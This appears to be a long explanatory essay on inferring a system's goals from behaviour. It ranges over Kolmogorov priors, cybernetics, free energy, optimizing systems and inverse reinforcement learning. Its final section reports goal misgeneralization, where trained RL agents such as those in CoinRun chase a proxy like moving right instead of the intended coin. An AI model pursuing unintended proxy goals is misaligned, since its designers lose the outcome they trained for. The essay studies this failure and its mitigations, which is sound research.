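Altair's own answer to the paradox uses coin flips. Every sequence of 20 flips of a fair coin has the same probability, about one in a million. Yet someone who sees 20 heads in a row concludes that the coin isn't fair, and someone who sees a jumble of heads and tails doesn't. They reach different conclusions because the alternatives to a fair coin have different prior probabilities. If one coin in ten thousand always lands heads, then after 20 heads the odds are about 105 to 1 that this is such a coin. A coin that always produces one particular jumble would explain that jumble just as well, but there are about a million possible jumbles, so a prior that covered them all would give each almost no probability.

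To generalize this, Altair proposes using Kolmogorov complexity, so that a target gets more prior weight if a shorter program can describe it. The prior penalty is then small for "all heads" or "the digits of pi in binary", but for an arbitrary sequence it roughly cancels the evidence from the sequence's improbability. There is therefore good reason to look for an explanation when a system reaches a state with a short description.

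A prior that favors simple descriptions can break the tie between cells 1 and 6 in the corridor. Suppose the observer thinks "at a wall" is a simple description and gives each wall a prior of 3/8 and each of the other three cells 1/12. The penalty is then 1.4 bits for cell 6, which is at a wall, and 3.6 bits for cell 1, leaving scores of 2.6 and 0.4 bits. But an observer who described positions by their distance from the start would find "one cell to the left" simpler than "four cells to the right". Swapping the two penalties would put cell 1 ahead by the same margin.

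The choice of language matters less in larger systems. A row of a hundred coins, all heads up, scores 100 bits relative to random tossing, and "all heads" takes only a handful of bits to say in any ordinary language. Altair's answer is convincing for cases like this but weak for the corridor, which involves only about 4 bits.

A more serious problem is that simple end states are common even where nobody aimed at anything. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry made this point in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). Moving bodies come to rest, cooling water freezes, and the universe drifts toward a uniform temperature at which no work is possible. Perry argued that people single out these states because they are striking, but that the states play no special part in causing what came before. Living things also tend toward maturity and death, and few people would call death the purpose of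 growing up. Perry thought that an event happens for the sake of a result only if it happens because it leads to that result.

Altair would count at least some of these as optimization. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair points out that an ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of water, and suggests that a system is being optimized whenever its complexity falls. *Defining optimization*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, similarly counts a system that settles into the same state from many starting points as an optimizer, though a boring one, and keeps the word "agent" for more interesting cases. This is consistent, but it changes the question, because a short description of the end state shows that the process wasn't random, not that anything had the end state as a goal.

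An observer can also make the opposite error and miss a real goal because it looks complicated. Altair argues that goals should be compressible, because an optimizer that represents its target is only one part of the system and so can't contain a description as large as the whole. Goals can still be quite complicated within that limit. When a locksmith cuts a key to fit a lock, the notches look arbitrary, and an observer who saw only the key would find nothing to explain. Someone who could also see the lock would notice that each notch matches a pin, so a description of the lock is nearly enough to describe the key. Altair's argument holds if the observer can inspect everything, including whatever represents the target, but that is much more information than the key's final state.

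### The final condition in cybernetics

The idea that a goal is a kind of ending played a large part in the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose without looking inside the system. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict the paths of enemy aircraft. They called active behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the system reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.

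In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a purposeful machine. They said a clock was not purposeful because its movement has no specific final condition. They conceded that their definition was vague, but thought the concept too useful to give up.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definition would make everything purposeful. He noted that it left "correlation" undefined. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading even the clock would be purposeful, since it eventually runs down and stops with its hands at a definite angle to the dial.

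Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) with the example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they asked what important difference it would make whether a person or a mechanism was steering. The example is persuasive because the car turns when the man turns, so it seems to be pursuing him regardless of where it ends up. If he jumped aside and the car hit a lamppost, nobody would conclude that hitting the lamppost had been its goal.

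The 1943 paper already contained what a better definition needs. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. They also described how this feedback can fail. A machine that steers toward a moving light may overshoot, overcorrect, and swing more and more widely until it misses. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water and spills it. Both examples show that a purposeful system can end in a state that was never its goal.

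*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) sets out two objections that the philosopher Israel Scheffler based on systems' failures to reach their goals. Later cybernetic theories identified a system's goal from the outcomes that such systems had achieved in past trials, so they cannot assign a goal to a system that never achieves it. Dropping the requirement of success creates the second problem, multiple goals. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird.

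Cybernetic theorists can't answer that the cat intends to catch a mouse, because they wanted to explain purposes without presupposing any, and intentions are purposes. They could say instead that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby considers this the obvious repair, but argues that its simplest versions either have counterexamples or become empty. Whether or not it works as a definition, it shifts the question from how the cat's wait ended to what the cat would have done in other circumstances.

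More recent philosophers of biology have made the possibility of failure central to their accounts of goal-directed activity. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, characterize such activity partly by a standard of correctness that it can fail to meet. The end-state rule can't provide such a standard, because a system can't fail if its goal is whatever state it reaches.

### Reading preferences off the usual states

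An observer can avoid putting so much weight on one final moment by asking which states a system occupies over a long period. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle invites this approach. In *The free-energy principle* (2010), Friston starts from the fact that living things keep to a narrow range of states. Fish are nearly always in water, so being out of water is a very improbable state for a fish. The surprise of a sensory observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the creature's model of the world, and Friston argues that creatures stay alive by keeping their average surprise low. They can't calculate surprise directly, so they minimize a quantity that is never smaller:

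free energy = surprise + mismatch between the creature's beliefs and the exact Bayesian answer

Perception reduces the mismatch, while action changes what the creature observes.

Friston also says in that paper that the more probable a state is for a given kind of creature, the more value it has. Taken literally, this lets an observer read a system's preferences directly from how often it is in each state. If the corridor agent moves right nine times out of ten forever, it will spend about 89% of its time in cell 6 and 10% in cell 5. The surprise of being in cell 6 is then 0.2 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for cell 5 and 19 bits for cell 0, so the agent appears to strongly prefer the right-hand end.

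Suppose instead that the floor is a moving walkway, and that the agent wants to be in cell 0 and always tries to go left. If the walkway still carries it right nine times out of ten, the long-run percentages are the same as before, so the observer would conclude that the agent prefers the place it is trying to leave.

Friston's argument from survival explains why such cases aren't the norm for living things. A creature that was seldom at the right temperature, or seldom had enough oxygen, wouldn't survive to be observed. The states an animal usually occupies are therefore good evidence of what it needs to stay alive, but much poorer evidence of its other goals. For example, a mountaineer whose goal is to reach summits may spend only ten minutes a year on them, compared with three thousand hours in bed.

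Researchers who apply the principle usually get an agent's preferences another way. In active inference, the theory of action that goes with the principle, they write the preferences into the model as probabilities of the outcomes the agent expects to observe, or estimate them from its choices. An agent on the walkway could then expect to be in cell 0 and be continually surprised to be elsewhere. The agent can fail to get what it prefers in this version, but only because the researchers don't infer its preferences from the states it usually occupies.

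Critics have long asked why a creature that minimizes surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the creature's model, and that animals like us don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that one could explain any behavior by adding suitable expectations. Their objection resembles the complaint about trivial goals, since saying that an animal explores because it expects to explore only restates what the animal does.

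Anil Seth and colleagues answered in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that agents in active inference choose actions partly for the information they will gain, so curiosity follows from the mathematics without a special expectation. This is a good reply about dark rooms, but it doesn't help an observer decide which outcomes an agent prefers once it has nothing left to learn, as with the corridor agent after it has explored all seven cells.

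There are also doubts about how widely the mathematics applies. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined simple linear systems with random noise and found that only a narrow range of them met the principle's conditions. Friston has compared the principle to Hamilton's principle in physics, which nobody tries to refute by experiment, and holds that experiments should instead test particular models built with it. If so, a claim about a system's goal has to rest on evidence for the particular model, not on the principle alone.

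### When an end state is good evidence

The rule fails most plainly when something interrupts the system. If the corridor agent's battery had died after two moves, the agent would have finished in cell 4, and an observer who didn't know about the battery would have inferred the wrong goal. Malfunctions can mislead observers for longer. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a malfunctioning system may tend reliably toward the wrong state. A heater with a faulty sensor might hold a room at 35°C all winter, although its goal, if it has one, is 20°C.

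End states also include many things nobody wanted. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position reduces the switch's disorder by one bit, and thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear elsewhere, perhaps as waste heat. Both the switch's correct position and the heat result from the action, and only someone who already knows what the agent cares about can tell which one it was aiming for.

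A state that is neither a failure nor a side effect may still not be what the system was optimizing for, because it may be a step toward something else. In Altair's introduction, a disinterested observer watches a person read a manual, drive to a store and pick up an oddly shaped piece of metal. Much later, a large quantity of corn grows nearby. The person was repairing a tractor. An observer who stopped watching at the store would have concluded that the person wanted the piece of metal. That is true in a way, but it would be a poor guide to what the person did next.

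End states are more informative when observers can predict where a system will finish but not how it will get there. Yudkowsky gives this as the condition under which describing a system as an optimizer is better than explaining it mechanically. For example, a taxi passenger who doesn't know the city can't predict the turns on the way to the airport, but can predict with some confidence where the ride will end. A coin that always lands heads doesn't meet the condition, because "it always lands heads" already describes everything the coin does, so adding that the coin wants to land heads doesn't improve the prediction.

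Repeated runs also help, because the observer subtracts the 2.3 bits for choosing the target only once. If the agent finishes in cell 6 on a first run, the observer can name cell 6 in advance for the next. Two runs that both end there give 8 bits of evidence against random moves, or 5.7 after the subtraction. Five runs give 17.7 after the subtraction, and by then chance is no longer a serious explanation. But the same calculation applies to an agent that finishes in cell 1 every time. That agent may be optimizing for being in cell 1, or it may have a fixed routine of going left three times and then right, which would take it somewhere else if it started in cell 5.

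## Targets a system returns to after being disturbed

Moving an agent to a different place partway through its run can show whether it is aiming for cell 1 or only following a fixed routine that ends there. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to reach a small set of states (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even when something disturbs it on the way.

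The routine of three moves left and one right passes half of this test, because a system following it ends in cell 1 from any of cells 0 to 3. But suppose the system starts in cell 2, and after its second move someone carries it from cell 0 to cell 3. Its remaining moves are one left and one right, so it finishes in cell 3. An agent trying to be in cell 1 would have used those two moves to walk back there.

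An agent that always goes right passes both halves of the test. It reaches cell 6 from all seven cells, and it returns there if moved away. An agent that flips a coin for each move has no such target, because its final cell changes from run to run, although it did have a goal under the end-state rule.

A review posted under Flint's essay objects that the part about disturbance is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system in its basin only gives it a new starting point. That is true if the state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as how far the agent is through its routine. An observer who records only the agent's cell misses this progress, but can discover it by moving the agent partway through a run.

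### A program that corrects its own estimate

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate, x, and moves it downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. Each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

At the starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After 100 steps the estimate is about 1.29, and after about 310 more it is within 0.001 of the answer, 1.4142. If someone pauses the program after those first 100 steps and overwrites the estimate with 10, the slope there is 3,920 and the next estimate is 6.08. The program gets within 0.001 of the same answer about 400 steps after the interruption, so the interference only delays it. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable while they were running.

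Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, but the program as printed in the essay is less robust than that:

| Estimate overwritten with | Next three estimates | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23, 4.70 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008, −1.012 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, −4.74 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0 (the slope is zero, so it stops) | 0 |
| 25 | −37.3, 170, −19,474 | Nowhere: it grows without limit |

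If the target set contains only √2, every number between 0 and about 15.8 is in the basin. If it contains both √2 and −√2, the basin runs from about −22.4 to 22.4, except for 0 and a few other points. Both descriptions satisfy the definition, and nothing in the program's behavior favors the first, even though it is the only one that matches what the programmer wanted.

### The ball and the robot

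A ball in a valley also qualifies. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone nudges it, but a barrier across the slope would stop it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target and the starting positions are the same, but the robot can lift the ball over the barrier.

Flint calls the difference robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. The ball has little robustness and the robot has more. But the robot also has new weaknesses. Changing one bit in its memory might disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

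Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it is moving, but a tree has no such easy division, even though it keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch and may sprout again from a stump.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target that it reaches just as well. Flipping a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point. No tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells. One commenter noticed that the change has to come before the system's decision. A heating system can be made to aim for a warmer room by turning up the dial or making the sensor read too low, but not so easily by altering the heater.

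Retargetability seems to be a promising but imperfect sign of a goal, because even the corridor agent with a fixed habit has some. Crossing two wires in its motor would send it to cell 0 instead of cell 6. But no equally small change would make it stop in cell 3, whereas an agent that stored the number of its destination could be sent to any of the seven cells by changing that number.

### How many targets fit

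Suppose an observer has established that the corridor agent returns to cell 6 from everywhere. The target set could be {6}, but it could also be {5, 6}, since an agent in cell 6 is in one of those two cells, or {0, 6}, which would make the goal "be at a wall". All 63 sets that contain cell 6 and are smaller than the basin fit the definition.

Flint's target set is very close to what mathematicians call an attractor. Textbooks often also require that the system stays in the set once it is there and that no smaller part of the set qualifies. The first requirement cuts the 63 candidates to six, and the second leaves only {6}.

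Outside the corridor, choosing the smallest set works less well. Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with materials, a blueprint, food and a power source. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it, so a finished house belongs in the target. But if the power source is a battery that the work always drains, the builders also drain it again whenever someone recharges it. The smallest set the chamber returns to therefore contains only states with a finished house and a flat battery, though the builders aren't trying to drain the battery. Flint suggests assuming an outside power supply, because any sealed system eventually runs down. That removes the battery from the target, but only because the observer decided beforehand that it didn't belong there.

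Disturbance does rule out some side effects. If someone sweeps up the sawdust, the builders won't put it back.

If the system is noisy, an observer also has to decide how reliably it must be in the target. An agent that goes right nine times out of ten spends 89% of its time in cell 6 and 99% in cells 5 and 6 together. An observer who requires 80% will report cell 6 alone as the target, but one who requires 95% will have to include cell 5.

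The definition doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target must be, either. Flint excludes the universe's drift toward maximum disorder because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already disordered, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint excludes decaying leaves and aging bodies for the same reason. A commenter argued the opposite, that a system that gets nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimizer. Another showed that the target can become a much smaller share of the basin without the agent getting better at anything. If someone adds ten switches to the corridor, each of which springs back to "off", there are 7,168 possible states instead of seven, and the system still ends in one of them. The target has gone from 1/7 of the basin to 1/7,168.

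Counting states doesn't work for continuous quantities. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that a small interval around a square root contains as many numbers as the whole positive range, and proposes comparing probabilities instead. If every starting estimate between 0 and 15.8 is equally likely, the chance of starting within 0.001 of √2 is about 1 in 8,000, so the program has done a lot of optimizing. An observer who expected it to start that close would see almost nothing to explain. Yudkowsky's measure in bits depends on the observer's expectations in the same way.

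The observer also chooses how to describe the states. Flint says that balls bouncing around a billiard table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But when a commenter proposed "all the balls are stationary" as the target, Flint agreed that the table then qualifies. Another commenter proposed "wreckage on the ground" as the target for a satellite in low orbit. The satellite doesn't return to its orbit after a push, but drag will bring it down from almost any starting position. If the satellite has thrusters that hold it in orbit, the observer has to decide whether they are part of the system or a disturbance to it.

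Krakovna and Kumar (2021) met a similar problem in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which applies Flint's ideas to a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules. They first counted an empty board as an optimizing system because it becomes empty again after someone adds a few live cells that soon die. They then realized that any finite pattern would count by this reasoning, and revised the essay.

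The definition admits too many targets, but it also leaves out some ordinary goals. If the corridor had no right-hand wall, an agent that wanted to be as far right as possible would never reach a final position, so it would have no target set. Commenters suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states. Flint was wary of this because some ranking fits whatever a system does, which is Altair's paradox again. One commenter answered that a rock in an otherwise empty universe does nothing when someone moves it, so a ranking that places some states above others wouldn't fit every response to disturbance. That seems right, but it only narrows the choice, since many rankings still fit an agent that returns to cell 6.

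Even when a system returns to a single clear target, that target may be the wrong one. The heater with the faulty sensor goes back to 35°C after someone opens a window, so disturbing it makes 35°C look like the intended temperature. Similarly, the agent on the moving walkway is trying to go left, but it returns to the right-hand end however often someone moves it. Flint would say that the agent and walkway together form an optimizing system whose target is the right-hand end. This is true of the pair, but we can't infer from it what the agent is trying to do.

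### What would happen without the system

Another way to attribute an objective to one part of the world is to imagine the world without that part. On this definition, a system optimizes whatever quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. The tidying robot's 11 bits came from this comparison.

One of the two counterexamples in Filan's essay on bottle caps is the cap itself. Without the cap, much of the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill, so the definition classifies the cap as an optimizer of water in the bottle. The wall beyond cell 6 in the corridor is a similar case. If the wall were removed, an agent that always goes right would walk past cell 6, so under the definition the wall is optimizing for the agent's being in cell 6.

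Filan admits that the cap isn't a compelling case, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "an optimizer". This objection doesn't apply to the second example, Filan's liver, because a liver is complicated. It seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing for money, but it makes a large difference to Filan's bank balance, because without it Filan would die and earn nothing. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do instead that would raise the balance further, given how the rest of the body works.

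One commenter proposed that the liver is better described as optimizing for its owner's health than for its owner's bank balance, because it affects the bank balance only through health. The commenter saw that this reasoning needs a stopping point. The liver affects health only through the blood's chemistry, and an observer who kept going would conclude that everything optimizes for its own immediate physical effects.

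Flint gives two reasons why the capped bottle is not an optimizing system. First, the basin and the target are the same set, the states with all the water inside. Second, a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A commenter replied that the first reason depends on an arbitrary choice of basin, because an observer could include states with molecules anywhere in the room. In a sealed room, a bottle whose cap let molecules in but not out would eventually collect nearly all of them. The second reason still holds, because it distinguishes this one-way cap from an ordinary one however the basin is defined.

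The first reason also excludes too much. Another commenter imagined a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which gives up that goal once anything disturbs the pieces. Its basin is the same as its target, like the bottle's, but it might go to great lengths to protect the board. Flint's answer about the cap therefore works for the water but leaves out systems that guard something without being able to restore it. Even the cap qualifies under another description, because it springs back into shape after a gentle squeeze. *Defining optimization* still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case.

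Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. In his view, a person who wants money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy, and the liver is one of the parts that system needs. Filan replied that the liver clearly is an optimizer, since it keeps conditions in the body stable, and that the question was only whether it optimizes for income.

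Filan has the stronger argument, as Flint's own test shows. The liver removes toxins that enter the blood, but it doesn't respond if a thief empties its owner's bank account, even though the owner may work longer hours. Disturbing one quantity at a time and watching how a particular part responds gives the answer most people would expect, but the observer has to single out a part, which Flint doesn't think is possible in general.

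The difference-making definition also misses real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have avoided shooting him. Filan then imagines playing Go well and trying to win, while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind, unnoticed. If Filan vanished or began to play very badly, Shin would take over and play better. Filan's side is therefore more likely to win without Filan, even though Filan is trying to win.

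Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case, at least against a weaker opponent, because the game then tends toward a win. But the system that tends toward a win includes Shin, who would step in if Filan were deliberately playing terrible moves, so the game would still tend toward a win. The definition therefore gives the right answer about the room whatever Filan is trying to do, as it did for the agent on the walkway.

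A reply to Filan's essay suggests that someone who only wanted their side to win would have let Shin play, so perhaps the player wants to win unaided or to have fun. But the player doesn't know Shin is there, as the reply acknowledges. It gives a starker example, in which a woman has lived her whole life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. The world has fewer paintings than it would without her, so by the difference-making definition she is optimizing for their destruction. Flint's test gives the same result, because if someone hangs new paintings where the button can destroy them, she will keep pressing and the paintings will disappear again. To discover what she wants, an observer would have to change what she believes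 about the button.

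## Experiments that tell rival goals apart

If someone told the woman what the button really does, her next move would show whether she wants paintings or just likes pressing it. We can't tell the corridor agent anything, but we can put it in situations where the five descriptions predict different moves. The agent starts in cell 2 and makes twelve moves instead of four. We try three changes, one at a time. First we move the coin to cell 0. Then we put the coin back in cell 6 and extend the corridor to cell 9. Finally we restore the original corridor and add a gate between cells 4 and 5 that opens only after the agent has visited cell 0.

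| Description | Coin in cell 0 | Corridor extended to cell 9 | Gate before cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wants the coin | Goes to 0 | Goes to 6 and keeps returning to it | Visits 0, then goes to 6 |
| (b) Wants to be as far right as possible | Goes to 6 | Goes to 9 | Visits 0, then goes to 6 |
| (c) Wants to be in cell 6 | Goes to 6 | Goes to 6 and keeps returning to it | Visits 0, then goes to 6 |
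| (d) Has a habit of moving right | Goes to 6 | Goes to 9 | Stops at 4 |
| (e) Wants to avoid the coin, picks the worst move | Same as (a) | Same as (a) | Same as (a) |

Moving the coin distinguishes (a) from (b), (c) and (d). The longer corridor distinguishes (b) from (c), and the gate distinguishes (d) from the goals. No test distinguishes (a) from (e), because the reversed signs in (e) always cancel.

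The gate distinguishes (b) from (d) only if the agent is patient enough. Suppose the agent's reward for each move is the number of the cell where it ends up. With γ = 0.9, walking to cell 4 and pressing against the closed gate earns 39.00, while the detour through cell 0 earns 38.95, so the agent stops at cell 4, like (d). With γ = 0.91, the detour wins by 45.2 to 43.4. Extending the corridor behind the gate to cell 9 avoids this problem by raising the value of the detour to 50.6 with γ = 0.9.

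If we also move the coin to cell 0, a single run is enough. Descriptions (a) and (e) predict that the agent stays in cell 0, and (d) predicts that it stops in cell 4. Under (b) and (c), it visits cell 0 and then heads for cell 9 or cell 6.

### How many environments are enough

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out which ambiguities an experimenter can remove by choosing the agent's environments. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, which excludes (e), and that its reward depends only on the state and stays the same throughout.

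Some ambiguity remains whatever the experimenter does. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which behavior is optimal. Amin and Singh consider this superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with every experiment. The rest of the ambiguity arises because two rewards can make the same behavior optimal in the environments tried so far but different behavior optimal in others. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition rules can remove all of this remaining ambiguity.

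Their method starts by finding the state with the highest reward for the agent. In the corridor, we could change the available moves so that an agent in cell 3 can either stay there or go to cell 6, and an agent in cell 6 can either stay there or go to cell 3. The agent's policy then shows which cell has the higher reward. We can test several pairs of cells at once, so three rounds are enough to find the highest-reward cell of the seven, and three more to find the lowest.

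Next, we offer the agent a choice between staying in another cell and a gamble that ends in either the best or the worst cell. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 40% chance of the best cell, the reward for staying is 40% of the way from worst to best. We test all the cells in parallel, and each experiment halves the range of possible answers, so six experiments fix each reward to within 1% of the full range. This brings the total to twelve experiments, and that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

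Few experimenters can change an environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried more than a thousand combinations of a single maze and a rule for picking a reward that fit the agent's behavior. Even with the best combination, the estimate for some cell was off by more than 5 on average. They also proved that an experimenter who always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

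Two environments can be enough to identify the reward if the agent makes informative mistakes. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, which makes it behave much like a Boltzmann-rational one. In the corridor, its reward has 14 entries, one for each cell and move, but we can get only seven independent numbers from its policy, one probability per cell. We can get seven more from a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition rules. Cao and colleagues prove that if the discount factors or transition rules differ enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant added everywhere.

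Comparing agents with different discount factors (γ) can separate the cell-6 reward from its shaped version, which no amount of data from one Boltzmann-rational agent could do. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent in cell 2 goes left 20% of the time under both rewards. With γ = 0.5, it goes left 45% of the time under the original reward and 15% under the shaped one. We built the shaped reward for γ = 0.9, so its extra terms don't cancel at γ = 0.5.

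*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition under which two such agents are enough. An experimenter can check it by computing the rank of a matrix. The corridor passes this test for two agents that differ only in their discount factors, but a ring of six cells fails. Every move around the ring switches the agent between even and odd cells, so a bonus for even cells would never affect its choices.

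Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward when some part of the world changes by itself, as the weather does. An agent might love rain, but its behavior won't reveal this because it can't affect the weather. That needn't matter for predicting what the agent will do. In a simulated grid with changing wind, they never identified the reward, but observing four agents in different wind conditions gave them enough information to find the best policy for any other wind conditions.

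The choice of environments matters more than their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a simple example with two grids that differ only in layout. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

These guarantees also depend on knowing a lot about the agents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a small test with two agents whose discount factors the observer didn't know. For every pair of discount factors tried, some reward explained both agents' behavior, but about 40% of those rewards worked badly on new tasks.

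Even when we know the discount factor, we have only a finite number of runs. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and an agent that gets a reward only in the second. The agent's actions have no effect on where it goes in one environment and a tiny effect in the other. The two environments pass Rolland's test, yet a reward with the opposite sign fits both policies almost perfectly. Someone who used that reward in an environment where actions mattered would do very badly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, not just whether they differ.

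### An object or a place

Psychologists have used a version of the moved-coin test to study how infants attribute goals. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants aged 6 and 9 months a hand that repeatedly reached for the same one of two toys. As *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* explains, she continued until the infants' looking time fell to a set level, then swapped the toys' positions. The hand now reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, which suggests that they expected it to keep reaching for the same one.

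Before the switch, "reaches for the bear" and "reaches to the left" fit every trial equally well, just as (a) and (c) both fit the original corridor run. Nothing the infants saw could have favored the bear, so they must have already been more inclined to see reaches as aimed at objects. Woodward's test is therefore evidence about the infants' prior, not about what the person reaching wanted. Experience may help form that prior, since Sommerville, Woodward and Needham later found the same pattern in three-month-olds who had first practiced reaching.

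Researchers have since found this effect with many other actions, including pointing, gazing and lifting, according to *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012). Infants can also attribute a goal to someone whose actions are somewhat inconsistent. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) describes an experiment by Duh and Wang in which 14-month-olds watched a person who sometimes switched between two objects. The infants attributed a goal only if the person's first three actions were all on the same object. They didn't attribute one when the early actions were mixed, even if the total number of actions on one object was the same.

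If the person had one fixed goal and made mistakes at a constant rate, Bayes' rule would give the same result whatever the order of the actions. The infants may have been allowing for a change of goal, as adults seemed to in Baker and colleagues' first experiment, or they may have stuck with their first impression.

### Agents that went past the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the moved-coin test on CoinRun agents whose training they controlled. They trained the agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then put it in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

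Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agents were aiming to move right or to reach the wall at the end. They let the agents pass through the wall, much as we extended the corridor to cell 9. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through and kept moving right.

The agents also had a second network, called the critic, that estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, whether or not the coin was there. The network that chose the moves behaved as if being farther right was better. The two networks therefore suggested different goals, neither of which was reaching the coin, and an observer would have had to choose between them to name one goal for the whole system.

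Other agents had different rival goals:

| Trained to | Changed in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cheese, always in the upper right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow line | Choice between a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials |
| Open chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

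The maze results are better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun results, because an agent that reaches a corner through unfamiliar mazes has to make detours, as at our gate. In CoinRun, "move right and dodge obstacles" could still be a habit, because the permeable wall distinguishes (b) from (c) but not from (d).

Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to reach coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, by contrast, Langosco's agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

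*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their largest expected regret instead of maximizing their average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses almost nothing on average, but its regret in that level is large, so the proposed objective penalizes it heavily. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training on average reward but not with the proposed objective. In its grid-world experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimizes the largest expected regret.

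Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent's choices in new situations reflect consistent preferences. They trained 108 agents to find either one object of a particular shape and color in a maze, or two such objects in order. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. To summarize an agent's preferences, they gave each object a score, with the probability of choosing one object over another depending only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

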